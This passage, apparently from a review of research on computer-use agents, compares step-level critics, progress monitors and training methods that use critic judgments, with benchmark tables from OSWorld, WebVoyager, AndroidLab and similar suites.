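| Best of two, SE-WSM prompt | 30.5% | 57.2% | 35.1% | 40.9% | 29.7% |
| Written feedback, untrained 8B critic | 26.6% | 55.1% | 37.9% | 39.9% | 29.2% |
| Written feedback, untrained 32B critic | 29.9% | 55.8% | 37.9% | 41.2% | 32.5% |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 22.1% | 53.6% | 32.5% | 36.1% | 32.4% |
| HiViG | 45.5% | 61.6% | 44.2% | 50.4% | 38.3% |

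Choosing between two candidates left Gemini's average almost unchanged, while written feedback from GUI-Critic-R1 lowered it by 5.3 points. This fits both the earlier argument that ranking is safer than interrupting and Lee and colleagues' objection that a score doesn't help when both candidates are bad.

On AndroidLab, GUI-Critic-R1 raised Qwen3-VL-32B's score from 44.2% to 49.3% but lowered Gemini-3-Flash's from 58.0% to 53.6%. In the *OS-Oracle* trials, it also raised the weaker agent's score and lowered the stronger agent's on both benchmarks. This matches the prediction in the theory section, since an agent that makes fewer mistakes has more correct steps that the critic can turn into mistakes.

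An agent's unaided success rate doesn't fully explain how much a critic helps, though. Both agents completed about 36% of WindowsAgentArena tasks unaided, and GUI-Critic-R1 lowered both rates. On the web benchmark, Qwen3-VL-32B completed only 13% of tasks unaided, which left many errors to fix, yet GUI-Critic-R1 made hardly any difference. A likely reason is that GUI-Critic-R1 was trained on phones. Lee and colleagues also describe a case where an agent meant to click "Sales" but aimed at the neighbouring "Catalog" icon. GUI-Critic-R1 accepted the stated intent and approved the click.

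The results for Gemini come from single runs. For Qwen3-VL-32B, Lee and colleagues repeated every trial three times, and some of the smaller differences changed sign. Best-of-two with the SE-WSM prompt first scored 11.7% on the web tasks, below the unaided agent's 13.0%, but averaged 16.5% in the repeated trials, against 12.6% for the unaided agent. GUI-Critic-R1 still helped on AndroidLab, averaging 49.0% against the unaided agent's 44.4%. HiViG's web result was also stable, at 25.5%, but its advantage on WindowsAgentArena shrank to 1.6 points.

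### How much of the gain comes from judging steps

HiViG's two components can run separately, which makes it possible to tell how much each contributes. These are the results on the web benchmark:

| Component | Qwen3-VL-32B | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13.0% | 30.5% |
| Judging proposed actions | 21.4% | 35.1% |
| Running history | 23.4% | 42.9% |
| Both | 25.3% | 45.5% |

Most of the apparent benefit of a better critic comes from the history. For Gemini, the history alone accounts for 12.4 of the 15 points. Judging proposed actions adds 4.6 points without the history but only 2.6 points (four tasks) with it. With Qwen3-VL-32B, it adds 8.4 points without the history and 1.9 with it.

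This makes sense given the audit by Dong and colleagues, which found that repeating an ineffective action was the most common decisive mistake. An agent that keeps only its last few screenshots may have no record that a click did nothing. In one AndroidLab-style failure that the history prevents, an agent tries to open a route planner, misses, and clicks the same spot again because nothing in its input shows that the first attempt failed.

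The model that keeps the history needs little special training. When Qwen3-VL-8B kept it without that training, Qwen3-VL-32B completed 24.7% of the web tasks, one task fewer than with the trained model.

Other ablations concern the judging of actions:

| Version of the critic | Web benchmark | AndroidLab |
|---|---|---|
| Full version, intent hidden in 30% of examples | 25.3% | 51.5% |
| Intent never hidden | 25.3% | 47.1% |
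| Intent hidden in 50% of examples | 26.0% | 49.3% |
| No marker on the screenshot | 20.8% | 46.4% |

The marker matters on both benchmarks. Without it, the critic has to work out what is under the click from a pair of coordinates. Hiding the intent helped only on AndroidLab, by 4.4 points, or about six tasks. Each figure is a single result with Qwen3-VL-32B as the agent, so the differences of a point or two between 30% and 50% mean little.

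HiViG roughly doubled the time per step, from 8.2 seconds to 17.4. Best-of-two took 32 to 42 seconds with a critic of the same size, because both the agent and the critic had to run twice. The history alone took 11.5 seconds, the least of any aid tested, and was also the most effective single aid.

Some mistakes remain. The critic approved a click on "dark red" when the user had asked for a red circle. The history once listed an alarm as deleted when the agent had only collapsed its settings, and an agent that relies on that entry would leave the task unfinished.

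### Similar accuracy, different effects

HiViG's critic and GUI-Critic-R1 are about equally accurate on OS-Critic Bench, at 59.3% and 59.5%, but they make different kinds of mistakes. The next table splits each critic's errors by type. The rates are calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores, assuming 382 good actions and 356 bad ones, the split that matches the 1.9% false-alarm rate in Lee and colleagues.

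| Critic | Accuracy | False alarms (share of good actions) | Missed errors (share of bad actions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.2% | about 35% | about 29% |
| OS-Oracle-7B | 68.0% | about 17% | about 48% |
| GPT-4o | 62.2% | about 25% | about 52% |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 59.5% | about 14% | about 69% |
| HiViG's critic | 59.3% | 1.9% | about 82% |

HiViG's critic flagged only about 70 of the 738 actions as wrong, but nine out of ten of those flags were correct. It caught fewer errors than any other critic in the table and almost never flagged a correct step. At these rates, a flawless ten-step run would have a 17% chance of at least one false alarm with HiViG's critic, 78% with GUI-Critic-R1 and 85% with OS-Oracle-7B. With the repair and spoil rates assumed in the theory section, HiViG's critic would help any agent that gets more than about 4% of its steps wrong, while GUI-Critic-R1 would help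 only those that get more than about 15% wrong.

The rates may not carry over exactly, because the actions in OS-Critic Bench come from a weak 7-billion-parameter model, and a stronger agent's mistakes could be harder to recognise. HiViG's low false-alarm rate also may not explain its whole lead, since HiViG uses the history, which GUI-Critic-R1 lacks. But even when HiViG judged actions without the history, it raised Gemini's web score by 4.6 points, while GUI-Critic-R1, which has the same accuracy, lowered it by 8.4.

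In *OS-Oracle*, agents sometimes completed fewer tasks with a more accurate critic. GPT-4o is more accurate than GUI-Critic-R1, but agents completed fewer tasks with it in three of the four comparisons. The largest gap was on AndroidWorld with Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the agent, where success was 24.0% with GPT-4o and 29.4% with GUI-Critic-R1, even though GPT-4o was more accurate on phone actions (62.8% to 59.1%). However, OS-Oracle-7B, the most accurate of the critics tried with the same agents, gave the best result every time.

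This is the best example in these trials of a more accurate critic producing a lower score, but it is a weak one. Both critics improved on the unaided agent's 22.4%, the more accurate one by less. The other two gaps are about one point each. Which critic is more accurate also depends on the measure, since GUI-Critic-R1 has the higher F1 for recognising good actions, 68.8% against 67.4%. Its lower false-alarm rate may explain its higher task score.

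The remaining losses show only that a critic can lower an agent's success rate. GUI-Critic-R1 lowered Gemini's success rate on all three benchmarks and UI-TARS's on OSWorld, but it is one of the less accurate critics, so its mistakes are enough to explain the losses. GPT-4o caused small losses when it guided UI-TARS, but there is no more accurate version of that critic to compare it with. The interrupting critic of Vasudev and colleagues did great harm despite being accurate, but that doesn't show that a less accurate version would have done better.

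### The same judge with better information

A cleaner experiment keeps the agent and the judge fixed and varies only how well the judge can predict an action's result. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. In its trials, the agent proposes three actions at every step, and a judge running on the same model picks one.

The judge worked under three conditions. In the first it saw only the current situation, in the second it also received a written prediction of each action's result, and in the third it saw real screenshots of the result. To get these screenshots, the researchers saved the state of the virtual machine, tried each candidate action and then restored the machine, which gave the judge an almost perfectly accurate view of what each action would do. In some trials the judge saw two or three steps ahead, with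 the agent choosing the further actions.

In some conditions, the agent and the judge also received a tutorial for each task. About a third of the tutorials came from the web, and a person had checked those by following the instructions. Gemini wrote the rest using web search. The table shows average success over three runs on 360 OSWorld tasks, with Qwen3-VL-32B as both agent and judge.

| What the judge sees | No tutorial, 15 steps | No tutorial, 50 steps | Tutorial, 15 steps | Tutorial, 50 steps |
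|---|---|---|---|---|
| (No judge) | 42.5% | 44.9% | 47.8% | 51.7% |
| Current situation only | 43.8% | 47.4% | 51.7% | 57.4% |
| Predicted result, in words | 44.2% | 48.2% | 47.8% | 54.0% |
| Real next screen | 44.7% | 46.8% | 49.4% | 57.5% |
| Real screens, two steps ahead | 48.0% | 50.6% | 51.6% | 57.7% |

The real next screen barely helped. Real screenshots of the next two steps added three to four points without a tutorial and almost nothing with one. The other two models Nguyen and colleagues tested, one weaker and one stronger, showed the same pattern with tutorials. On ScienceBoard, a set of 169 tasks in scientific software, real screenshots produced at most small gains, none of them statistically significant.

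The judge's choices hardly improved when it could see what would actually happen after each action, which is strong evidence against the idea that pre-execution critics fail mainly because they have to guess. Nguyen and colleagues had Gemini classify 2,116 failed runs in which the judge had this information. The most common problem was that the judge didn't recognise whether the task was complete, so it picked an action that ended the run too early. The second most common was that it didn't understand what remained to be done. It often chose an action that had already failed, although the screenshots showed that the action would fail again.

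Wrong predictions lowered task success. With tutorials and a 50-step limit, the smallest model, Qwen3-VL-8B, completed 46.8% of tasks when the judge saw only the current situation and 40.2% when the judge also received text predictions. The researchers attribute such losses to details the model made up.

Giving the tutorial only to the judge raised success for all three models at both step limits, by between 0.5 and 7.0 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-8B with a 50-step limit gained the most, rising from 32.5% to 39.5%. The agent was the same in both conditions, so the improvement must have come from the judge's choices. Knowing how a task is supposed to go seems to matter more for choosing an action than knowing what the next screen will look like.

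In none of these conditions did giving the judge better information lower success by more than the noise. However, Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure how often the judge's individual choices were right. Real screenshots certainly give the judge more accurate information, but they may barely change its step fidelity, which would explain an unchanged success rate. All the judges also came from one model family and had no training in comparing future screens. A judge with that training might benefit more from seeing them.

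### Checking only at risky moments

The critics described so far judge every step, but *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* lets a small agent work on its own until one of two monitors detects a possible problem. Both monitors are small text classifiers that read the agent's recent reasoning and actions but not screenshots, so they need little enough compute to run at every step.

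When the first monitor detects that the agent is stuck, for example because it keeps repeating an action, a larger model takes over. The second monitor detects milestones, points at which the agent seems to have completed a meaningful part of the task. At each milestone, a stronger model receives the steps taken since the last approved milestone, a screenshot from that milestone and a current one. It checks whether the agent is making progress and whether the screen matches what the user wanted. If either check fails, the larger model takes over.

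These are the results on OSWorld with Kimi K2.5 as the larger model:

| Agent | Success | Cost per task | Steps by the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B alone | 43.3% | $0.022 | 0% |
| EvoCUA-8B with monitors | 58.2% | $0.051 | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B alone | 30.8% | $0.018 | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with monitors | 59.3% | $0.078 | 62.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 alone | 60.1% | $0.132 | 100% |

The large gains of 15 and 28 points come from a more capable model doing the difficult steps itself, not from feedback, since the small agent gets no advice on how to do better. The combined system never did better than the more capable model did alone, but the monitors let it achieve nearly the same success at 40% to 60% lower cost.

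It does matter when the larger model is called. With a check by the larger model every few steps instead of monitors, the best interval reached 55.1% on OSWorld at $0.07 per task, while EvoCUA-8B with monitors reached 58.2% at $0.05. On WebArena, with a different pair of models, regular checks reached 52.5% and monitors 58.8%. Runs there last only about ten steps, so a check at a fixed interval easily comes too early or too late.

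The two monitors also differ greatly in accuracy. Measured against labels from a stronger language model, the stuck monitor has an F1 of 91.5% and the milestone monitor has an F1 of only 62.0%. About four in ten of the milestones the second monitor reports are wrong, yet adding it to the stuck monitor improved success on both benchmarks. It can help despite these false alarms because each one only triggers a check, and if the check finds nothing wrong, the small agent carries on as before.

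## Training experiments that use only the critic's judgments

An agent guided by a critic during a task needs the critic in every run and relies on its judgments being right at that moment, whereas an agent trained with a critic can run without it afterward. Some training experiments leave the outcome reward out of the update, so the critic's judgment alone determines whether a step is treated as good or bad. These experiments show most directly what an agent learns from a critic's judgments. In most of them, task success still has an indirect influence because it determines which runs supply the training data.

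### Keeping only the good steps

The simplest way to train on a critic's judgments is to imitate the steps it approves and ignore the rest. He, Chawla and colleagues (2025) call this step-level filtering in *WebSTAR*. They had an OpenAI computer-use model attempt 1,326 web tasks 16 times each and kept the 13,338 runs that GPT-4o judged successful. The usual practice is to train an agent on every step of such runs, but *WebSTAR* grades each step first.

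The grader is o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. It sees recent screenshots with a marker on the target of the proposed action, but not the result. It works out what the action is meant to achieve, proposes three alternatives, and gives a score from 0 to 10, with a lower score if an alternative is clearly better. The agent then learns only from steps that score above 5:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{n} m_n \log \pi(t_n, a_n \mid \text{history}_n), \qquad m_n = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_n > 5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

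Here *a<sub>n</sub>* is the action at step *n*, *t<sub>n</sub>* is the written reasoning before it, *s<sub>n</sub>* is its score and π is the agent. GPT-4o's verdict determines which runs are used, but the formula includes no outcome reward. Rejected steps stay in the history. In the spreadsheet run, for example, the agent would not learn to click "Activities" but could still learn to press Esc once the window overview has appeared.

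The 2025 version of *WebSTAR* describes the dataset as 13,300 trajectories with 100,000 graded steps. In the ACL conference version, He, Chawla and colleagues (2026) count 267,000 graded steps from the same number of trajectories.

Fewer than half of the steps in the successful runs passed the filter. Training on all 97,000 steps of one set of runs gave an agent that completed 29.9% of tasks on WebVoyager, a benchmark on live websites. Training on the 46,000 approved steps gave 39.6%. The main comparison, with a 7-billion-parameter agent and four runs per task, has 95% confidence intervals:

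| Benchmark | All steps of successful runs | Approved steps only |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 32.6% ± 3.5 | 43.4% ± 3.8 |
| Mind2Web-Live | 14.8% ± 6.2 | 17.2% ± 4.6 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 12.3% ± 3.9 | 17.0% ± 5.7 |

The gain on WebVoyager is clear. The intervals overlap on the other two benchmarks, though a 32-billion-parameter agent gained more on them, rising from 14.5% to 20.4% on one and from 14.5% to 23.8% on the other. The paper's headline result for the smaller agent on WebVoyager, 47.0%, is higher than that agent's average over four runs.

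The filter achieved this with a mediocre critic. The critic, o4-mini, agreed with the researchers' hand labels on 73 of 100 steps, rejecting 16 of the 52 good steps and accepting 11 of the 48 bad ones. With the repair and spoil rates from the theory section, a critic with these error rates would help an agent during a task only if the agent erred on more than about 14% of its steps. As a filter, it lowers the share of bad steps from 48% to 23%, and wrongly rejecting good steps only reduces the amount of training data.

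The strictness of the filter matters little at cut-offs of 4 and above. With the data fixed at 100,000 steps, cut-offs of 4, 5, 6 and 8 gave between 40.2% and 43.3% on WebVoyager, with the best result at 5. A cut-off of 2 gave 29.7%, no better than training on everything. A higher cut-off needs many more runs to yield the same number of steps.

Grading every step with o4-mini is expensive, so the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model, StepRM, to reproduce its scores from 200,000 graded steps. Both graders then filtered a fresh pool of steps:

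| Agent and benchmark | All steps | Filtered by o4-mini | Filtered by StepRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, WebVoyager | 27.0% | 38.4% | 35.4% |
| 7B, Mind2Web-Live | 6.3% | 18.5% | 13.2% |
| 7B, Online-Mind2Web | 9.5% | 17.3% | 13.0% |
| 32B, WebVoyager | 33.4% | 45.4% | 45.7% |
| 32B, Mind2Web-Live | 8.9% | 20.5% | 20.0% |
| 32B, Online-Mind2Web | 13.1% | 16.5% | 15.3% |

The larger agent did about equally well with either grader, but the smaller one did three to five points worse with StepRM, so *WebSTAR*'s description of the two graders as on par holds only for the larger agent. Filtering with StepRM, the cheaper grader, still worked much better than no filtering in five of the six comparisons.

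### Mistakes that agents make themselves

The *WebSTAR* data come from a strong teacher, which may rarely run into the problems a weaker student does. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* therefore builds its training data around agents' own mistakes. For each of 20,000 tasks, an agent makes four attempts, and 32 rounds of further exploration follow. When an attempt succeeds, the system returns to states where the agent often proposes bad actions and lets it try again, which uncovers new mistakes. When an attempt fails, the system returns to a point after the mistake and has an agent recover using written advice.

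The two critics described earlier, which judge whether an action makes sense and whether it worked, then mask the wrong steps. These steps stay in the history, but the agent doesn't learn to imitate them. *WebSTAR* does the same, but this method also trains on the good steps of failed runs. A judge of whole runs guides the exploration, but its verdict isn't used in the loss. On 200 steps, the critics agreed with human experts 88.7% and 90.6% of the time.

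A 32-billion-parameter agent trained on 800,000 of these steps completed 47.4% of OSWorld tasks and solved 33.8% in all four of its runs. The masking's contribution is unknown because the main comparisons don't include a version without it. The data as a whole did outperform human demonstrations, with a 7-billion-parameter agent reaching 21.4% on OSWorld after training on 100,000 of these steps and 16.1% after training on the same number from human demonstrations.

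Another comparison varied the proportion of training steps in which the agent notices and corrects an earlier mistake. Task success was highest when these steps made up 10% of the data. At 30%, the success rate fell to 14.8%, lower than with none. All of these steps had passed the critics, so changing the mix of approved steps was enough to lower task success. The researchers attribute the drop to ineffective reflection, and some of the finished agent's failures do come from reconsidering too often and running out of steps.

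### Learning from rejected steps

Filtering ignores the information in rejected steps, but *STEVE* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) used both kinds of verdict. GPT-4o compared the screens before and after each action and labelled the action good or bad. Training then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), with no outcome reward. KTO makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely relative to a fixed copy of the agent. It suits recorded runs because it doesn't need a good and a bad action from the same screen.

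On WindowsAgentArena, the agent trained with KTO completed 14.2% of the 154 tasks, compared with 7.1% after supervised training. Part of the gain may come from locating on-screen targets more accurately. In a separate test, supervised training on approved steps made the model worse at locating small buttons and icons, and KTO reduced this ability less. GPT-4o's labels agreed with humans' on 92.3% of the good actions in the first seven steps of a run, but agreement fell in later steps, where judging an action depends more on what happened before it.

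In *SEAgent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on software it didn't know. Their critic reads each complete run, then labels every action correct or incorrect. An action labeled correct becomes the reference answer for its screen. The agent proposes several new actions for that screen, and GRPO rewards each according to how closely it matches the reference in type, position or text. A second loss, with a fifth of the weight, pushes the agent away from actions labeled incorrect. The critic also judges whether each run succeeded, which influences the choice of new tasks but not the reward.

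This method alone raised the success rate on five OSWorld applications from 11.3% to 30.6%. Training a separate specialist for each application gave 32.2%. The best result, 34.5%, also required a stage of supervised training on the specialists' successful runs.

The critic in *SEAgent* is SE-WSM-7B, whose accuracy was close to chance on the difficult key steps of *CUARewardBench*. Training with a critic that is poor at hard cases can therefore still improve an agent a great deal, presumably because most steps in the agent's early runs are easier to judge. The experiment doesn't show how much more the agent would have improved with a better critic.

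### Grading actions that the computer never carries out

*SEAgent* rewards an agent for copying an approved action. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-CUA*, have the critic judge every new proposal directly. Each of ten rounds works as follows:

1. The current agent attempts 256 web tasks with up to 20 steps each, choosing its actions with some randomness. The researchers save the screenshot and history at every step of the runs in which the agent gave a final answer, whether or not it was right.
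2. At each saved state, the agent proposes several new actions, each with its reasoning.
3. The critic receives the task, the history, the proposed action and the screenshot with the target marked. It predicts what would happen and returns 1 or 0. The computer doesn't carry out any of the proposals.
4. GRPO compares the proposals made at the same state and updates the agent.

The update uses no outcome reward. The method also avoids the problem of summed scores, because it compares an action only with alternatives at the same state. However, the reward does not reflect whether a promising action helped complete the task.

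A controlled comparison on WebVoyager varied the reward source while drawing training states from the same set of successful runs. The agent, Qwen3-VL-4B, completed 27.5% of tasks before training. After training with rule-based rewards, which require a proposed action to match the one in the successful run, it completed 34.7%. It completed 36.6% after training with a critic of its own size and model family, and 36.8% with GPT-5-mini as the critic.

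Rule-based rewards have two weaknesses that a critic can avoid. They penalise valid alternatives, such as double-clicking the fill handle when the recorded run dragged it. They also treat every action in a successful run as correct, so in the spreadsheet run they would reward another click on "Activities". Still, the critics lead by only about two points, which is less than the width of the confidence intervals that *WebSTAR* reports for its own WebVoyager tests, with four runs per task.

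### Strictness and ranking

Training with either critic gave almost the same result, although GPT-5-mini was much stricter. Its rewards averaged about 0.5 during training, compared with above 0.7 for the small critic. *PRO-CUA* attributes the similar results to GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward from each reward.

Suppose the agent in the spreadsheet example has just highlighted the two filled cells and proposes four actions. Three imaginary critics score them, with the difference from each critic's average in brackets:

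| Proposed action | Lenient critic | Strict critic | Confused critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drag the fill handle to the last row | 0.9 (+0.3) | 0.7 (+0.3) | 0.1 (−0.3) |
| Click the next empty cell to continue by hand | 0.7 (+0.1) | 0.5 (+0.1) | 0.3 (−0.1) |
| Drag across the same two cells again | 0.5 (−0.1) | 0.3 (−0.1) | 0.5 (+0.1) |
| Click "Activities" | 0.3 (−0.3) | 0.1 (−0.3) | 0.7 (+0.3) |
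| Average | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The lenient and strict critics give the agent the same training signal, because GRPO subtracts the average score, which removes any constant difference between them. The confused critic is as strict as the strict one, but it trains the agent to click "Activities". GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, but this doesn't affect the comparison because the standard deviation is the same for all three critics here.

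Real verdicts in *PRO-CUA* are either 1 or 0, so a stricter critic has to reject some actions that a lenient one would approve, rather than lower every score by the same amount. Suppose the lenient critic approves the first three of the four actions and the strict critic approves only the first two, giving averages of 0.75 and 0.5, close to the real ones. With the lenient critic, the advantages are +0.58 for the first three actions and −1.73 for the last. With the strict critic, they are +1 for the first two and −1 for the others. Both critics encourage the best action and discourage the worst, but the lenient critic encourages the third action, the redundant drag, while the strict critic discourages it. Strictness can therefore change what the agent learns about borderline actions, even if it made no visible difference on WebVoyager.

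Wrong approvals do the most damage at the states where the agent is weakest. If all eight proposals at a state are bad and the critic approves one, that action gets the same large advantage as a single good action among eight would. He, Yang and colleagues present this weighting as a strength because it strongly reinforces rare good actions at difficult states.

They also argue that training tolerates a noisy critic better than best-of-N does, because training averages over many judgments, while a mistake in best-of-N immediately determines what the agent does. This holds for random mistakes but not for systematic ones, as explained in the theory section.

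The comparison measured how often the two critics approved actions, not how often they agreed with human labels. GPT-5-mini may have been more accurate, or, as the researchers suspect, it may have rejected valid exploration. The result is evidence that training can tolerate a difference in strictness. It doesn't show whether training can tolerate a difference in per-step accuracy, because the size of that difference is unknown.

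### What the full method adds

The full version of *PRO-CUA* also trains on states from runs that ended with a wrong answer. The other two methods in the table learn only from successful runs, and GPT-5 judges the final results.

| Agent and training | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 27.5% | 18.1% | 16.7% |
| 4B, imitating successful runs | 29.7% | 26.4% | 23.7% |
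| 4B, rule-based rewards | 34.7% | 27.8% | 29.9% |
| 4B, *PRO-CUA* | 42.4% | 34.7% | 28.8% |
| 8B, before training | 25.6% | 20.8% | 12.2% |
| 8B, imitating successful runs | 31.8% | 23.6% | 26.9% |
| 8B, rule-based rewards | 33.8% | 25.0% | 26.2% |
| 8B, *PRO-CUA* | 43.2% | 30.6% | 28.2% |

*PRO-CUA* gave the best result in five of the six comparisons. The exception was the 4B agent on Online-Mind2Web, which scored 28.8% with *PRO-CUA* and 29.9% with rule-based rewards. The training tasks were most similar to those in WebVoyager, so the large gains there may partly reflect familiarity with similar tasks.

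Replacing the rules with a critic on the same states added about two points to the 4B agent's WebVoyager score, and adding states from unsuccessful runs brought nearly six more. The critic apparently helped mainly by making these states usable, since a failed run provides no correct action for a rule to match. But the extra states also meant more training, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the effect of learning from failures.

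### Training on written feedback

A single score for a whole step can't distinguish a sensible plan from a badly aimed click. *ComputerSD* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses written feedback to separate the two. Unlike the other methods in this section, it also includes an outcome reward in its update, but it offers a useful comparison between scores and text.

After every action, a critic compares the screens and writes what the agent should have done and what it should have avoided, along with a score. The agent doesn't act on this advice. Instead, the system adds the advice to the input from before the action and recalculates how likely the agent would have been to write each word of its original response:

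$$\delta = \log \pi(\text{word} \mid \text{history, advice}) - \log \pi(\text{word} \mid \text{history})$$

The calculation is done on tokens, which are words or word fragments. If the advice after the stray click was to drag the fill handle, the small square at the corner of the selection, the coordinates of "Activities" would become less likely and δ would be negative for them. The words that state the intention to use the fill handle might become more likely. Training can therefore treat parts of the same response differently. After training, the agent works without the advice.

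These shifts are unreliable on their own. The advice lowered the probability of more than 80% of tokens at correct steps and raised the probability of nearly 20% of tokens at incorrect steps. A gate therefore gives more weight to the shifts that agree with the critic's score.

Qwen3-VL-8B completed 33.8% of OSWorld-Verified tasks before training, averaged over three evaluation runs. Training with the outcome reward alone raised this to 37.9%. Adding scalar step scores, summed over each run, to the outcome reward gave 37.4%, so the scores did not help in that form. *ComputerSD*, which uses written feedback, reached 39.8%, about two points above the outcome reward alone.

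The quality of the feedback mattered less than one might expect. The critic was trained on labels from Kimi K3, a larger model, and agreed with it on 85.3% of held-out steps. Without this training, the critic agreed on only 29.9%, yet the agent still reached 38.0% task success. Agreement was low largely because only 41.6% of the untrained critic's replies had the required format. If the incorrectly formatted replies were counted as disagreements, the untrained critic agreed with Kimi K3 on about 72% of the correctly formatted ones.

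Using the feedback badly did more harm. With the same critic but no gate, the agent's score fell to 36.6%. It fell to 35.0% when fixed advice written before the run replaced the feedback on each step. An agent can complete a task in several ways, and advice for one way can make it less likely to take correct steps in another.

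## Training experiments that combine critic scores with outcome rewards

An outcome reward treats every step of a run alike, while a critic scores steps individually but misjudges many of them. The results of training on both signals depend a lot on how they are combined. In the *ComputerSD* experiment, adding summed step scores to the outcome reward produced a slightly worse agent than using the outcome reward alone. Other combinations have worked better, though not always.

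### Adding two advantages

Hao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *StainFlow*, trained phone agents with a weighted sum of two advantages, and Shang and colleagues adopted the same formula for desktop agents:

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,A_{i,t}^{\text{process}}$$

The first term is the usual GRPO advantage of run *i*, which standardises the run's outcome reward over all runs of the same task. The second term standardises the critic's score for step *t*, using the mean and standard deviation of the scores for every step in those runs. The coefficient α sets the critic's weight, and both teams used 0.5.

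The formula standardises each signal separately, so the units of the critic's scores don't matter. A step's process advantage depends only on its own score, whereas the *DeepSeekMath* version adds up the scores of all later steps. Using only the step's own score avoids many of the problems with summed rewards, but that score then has to reflect whether the step helped later, so both teams use hindsight critics.

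Suppose an agent attempts the spreadsheet task four times and succeeds once. The successful run has an outcome advantage of +1.73 and the failed runs have −0.58. If the step scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, three of the steps might come out like this:

| Step | Critic's score | Outcome advantage | 0.5 × process advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant step in the successful run | 0.16 | +1.73 | −0.68 | +1.05 |
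| Good step in a failed run | 0.64 | −0.58 | +0.28 | −0.30 |
| Perfect step in a failed run | 1.0 | −0.58 | +1.00 | +0.42 |

Training still reinforces the redundant step, though less than the rest of the run, and still mildly discourages the good step in the failed run. It reinforces a step in a failed run only if the step scores above 0.79.

The outcome term also limits the damage from a wrong score. If the critic mistakenly gives 0 to a good step in the successful run, the step's advantage is still +0.73. The amount of protection depends on how often the agent succeeds. The next table shows the two extreme cases, with the same mean and standard deviation for the step scores.

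| Successful runs out of four | Step scored 0 in a successful run | Step scored 1 in a failed run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | +1.00 |
| 1 | +0.73 | +0.42 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.42 | −0.73 |
| 4 | −1.00 | |

When an agent rarely succeeds, a critic does little harm by giving good steps low scores in successful runs, but it can reinforce mistakes by giving bad steps high scores in failed runs. Once the agent usually succeeds, low scores for good steps can discourage them. A critic that works well early in training may therefore work less well later.

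When all four runs fail, the outcome advantages are all zero and only the critic provides a training signal. The step scored 0.64 gets +0.28 and the one scored 0.16 gets −0.68. This is common on hard tasks. If an agent has a 5% chance of completing a task, all runs in a group of eight will fail about two-thirds of the time.

In such a group, however, nothing corrects the critic's errors. Standardising the scores also puts some steps above average unless all scores are equal. If all four runs edit last month's spreadsheet by mistake, training still reinforces the steps that the critic scores highest.

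### Scoring steps within subgoals

The adaptive-group method that Shang and colleagues published in October 2026 uses one model, Qwen3.6-27B, in five roles:

1. **Grouping.** The model reads the user's instruction and the agent's written responses, without screenshots, and divides the run into consecutive groups of steps that pursue the same subgoal.
2. **Reference.** For each group, it writes down the state the group should reach, the constraints to check and a sensible procedure. The agent may use another procedure that satisfies the instruction.
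3. **Scoring actions.** It looks at the group's screenshots and labels each action twice, once for whether the action worked and once for how much it contributed to the subgoal. A fixed table converts the two labels into a score. A completed action scores 0.8 if it was useful and efficient and 0.6 if it was useful but inefficient, while any failed or harmful action scores 0.
4. **Scoring groups.** It labels the whole group in the same two ways, based on its written judgments of the actions, and uses the same table.
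5. **Revision.** With the results of all groups in view, it corrects the group scores, for example when a later group had to repair an earlier one.

The process reward is the action's score multiplied by the revised score of its group:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{group}(t)}$$

A step therefore scores high only if it worked and its group helped with the task. Steps that correctly fill in last month's spreadsheet score low because, as a group, they don't help with the task.

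The product can penalize a correct recovery. In the real trajectory behind the spreadsheet example, the critic put the first attempt to fill the column in its own group and judged that group exploratory because the column was still empty. An exploratory group scores at most 0.4, so pressing Esc, which scores 0.8 as an action, gets at most 0.32. That is below average with the numbers above, so the critic's term would count slightly against the recovery.

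Grouping makes the critic more accurate. Its agreement with the human labels in *CUARewardBench* is 81.3%, but falls to 75.7% if the whole run forms one group and to 73.7% with fixed windows of five screenshots. Agreement also falls to 76.6% with the action scores alone and to 73.3% with the group scores alone. Shang and colleagues didn't train agents with these weaker versions, so the comparison doesn't show how much the extra accuracy helps the agent.

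They did train UI-TARS-1.5-7B on three OSWorld applications, with eight runs per task and up to 30 steps per run. These are the success rates, averaged over three evaluation runs:

| Training | Chrome | Impress (slides) | Calc (spreadsheets) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 32.1% | 7.6% | 22.6% |
| Outcome reward only | 37.0% | 41.6% | 12.8% | 30.4% |
| Outcome reward and SeekJudge | 38.3% | 41.1% | 14.9% | 31.4% |
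| Outcome reward and adaptive groups | 43.4% | 43.3% | 17.0% | 34.5% |

The outcome reward alone accounts for 7.8 of the 11.9 points gained with adaptive groups. With SeekJudge, success is one point higher overall than with the outcome reward alone, but half a point lower on Impress. When Wan and colleagues repeated training runs with the same reward, test success typically varied by about two points, so these differences are too small to distinguish the two. The 4.1 points from adaptive groups look more like a real effect, but they amount to about six tasks.

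The test also probably included some or all of the training tasks. The published rates fit test sets of 46 or 47 tasks per application, which is every task OSWorld has for these three applications. Agents can do much better on tasks they trained on than on new ones. Wan and colleagues' version of the same agent, trained with the scoring scripts as the reward, completed 41% of its Chrome training tasks but only 13% of held-out Chrome tasks.

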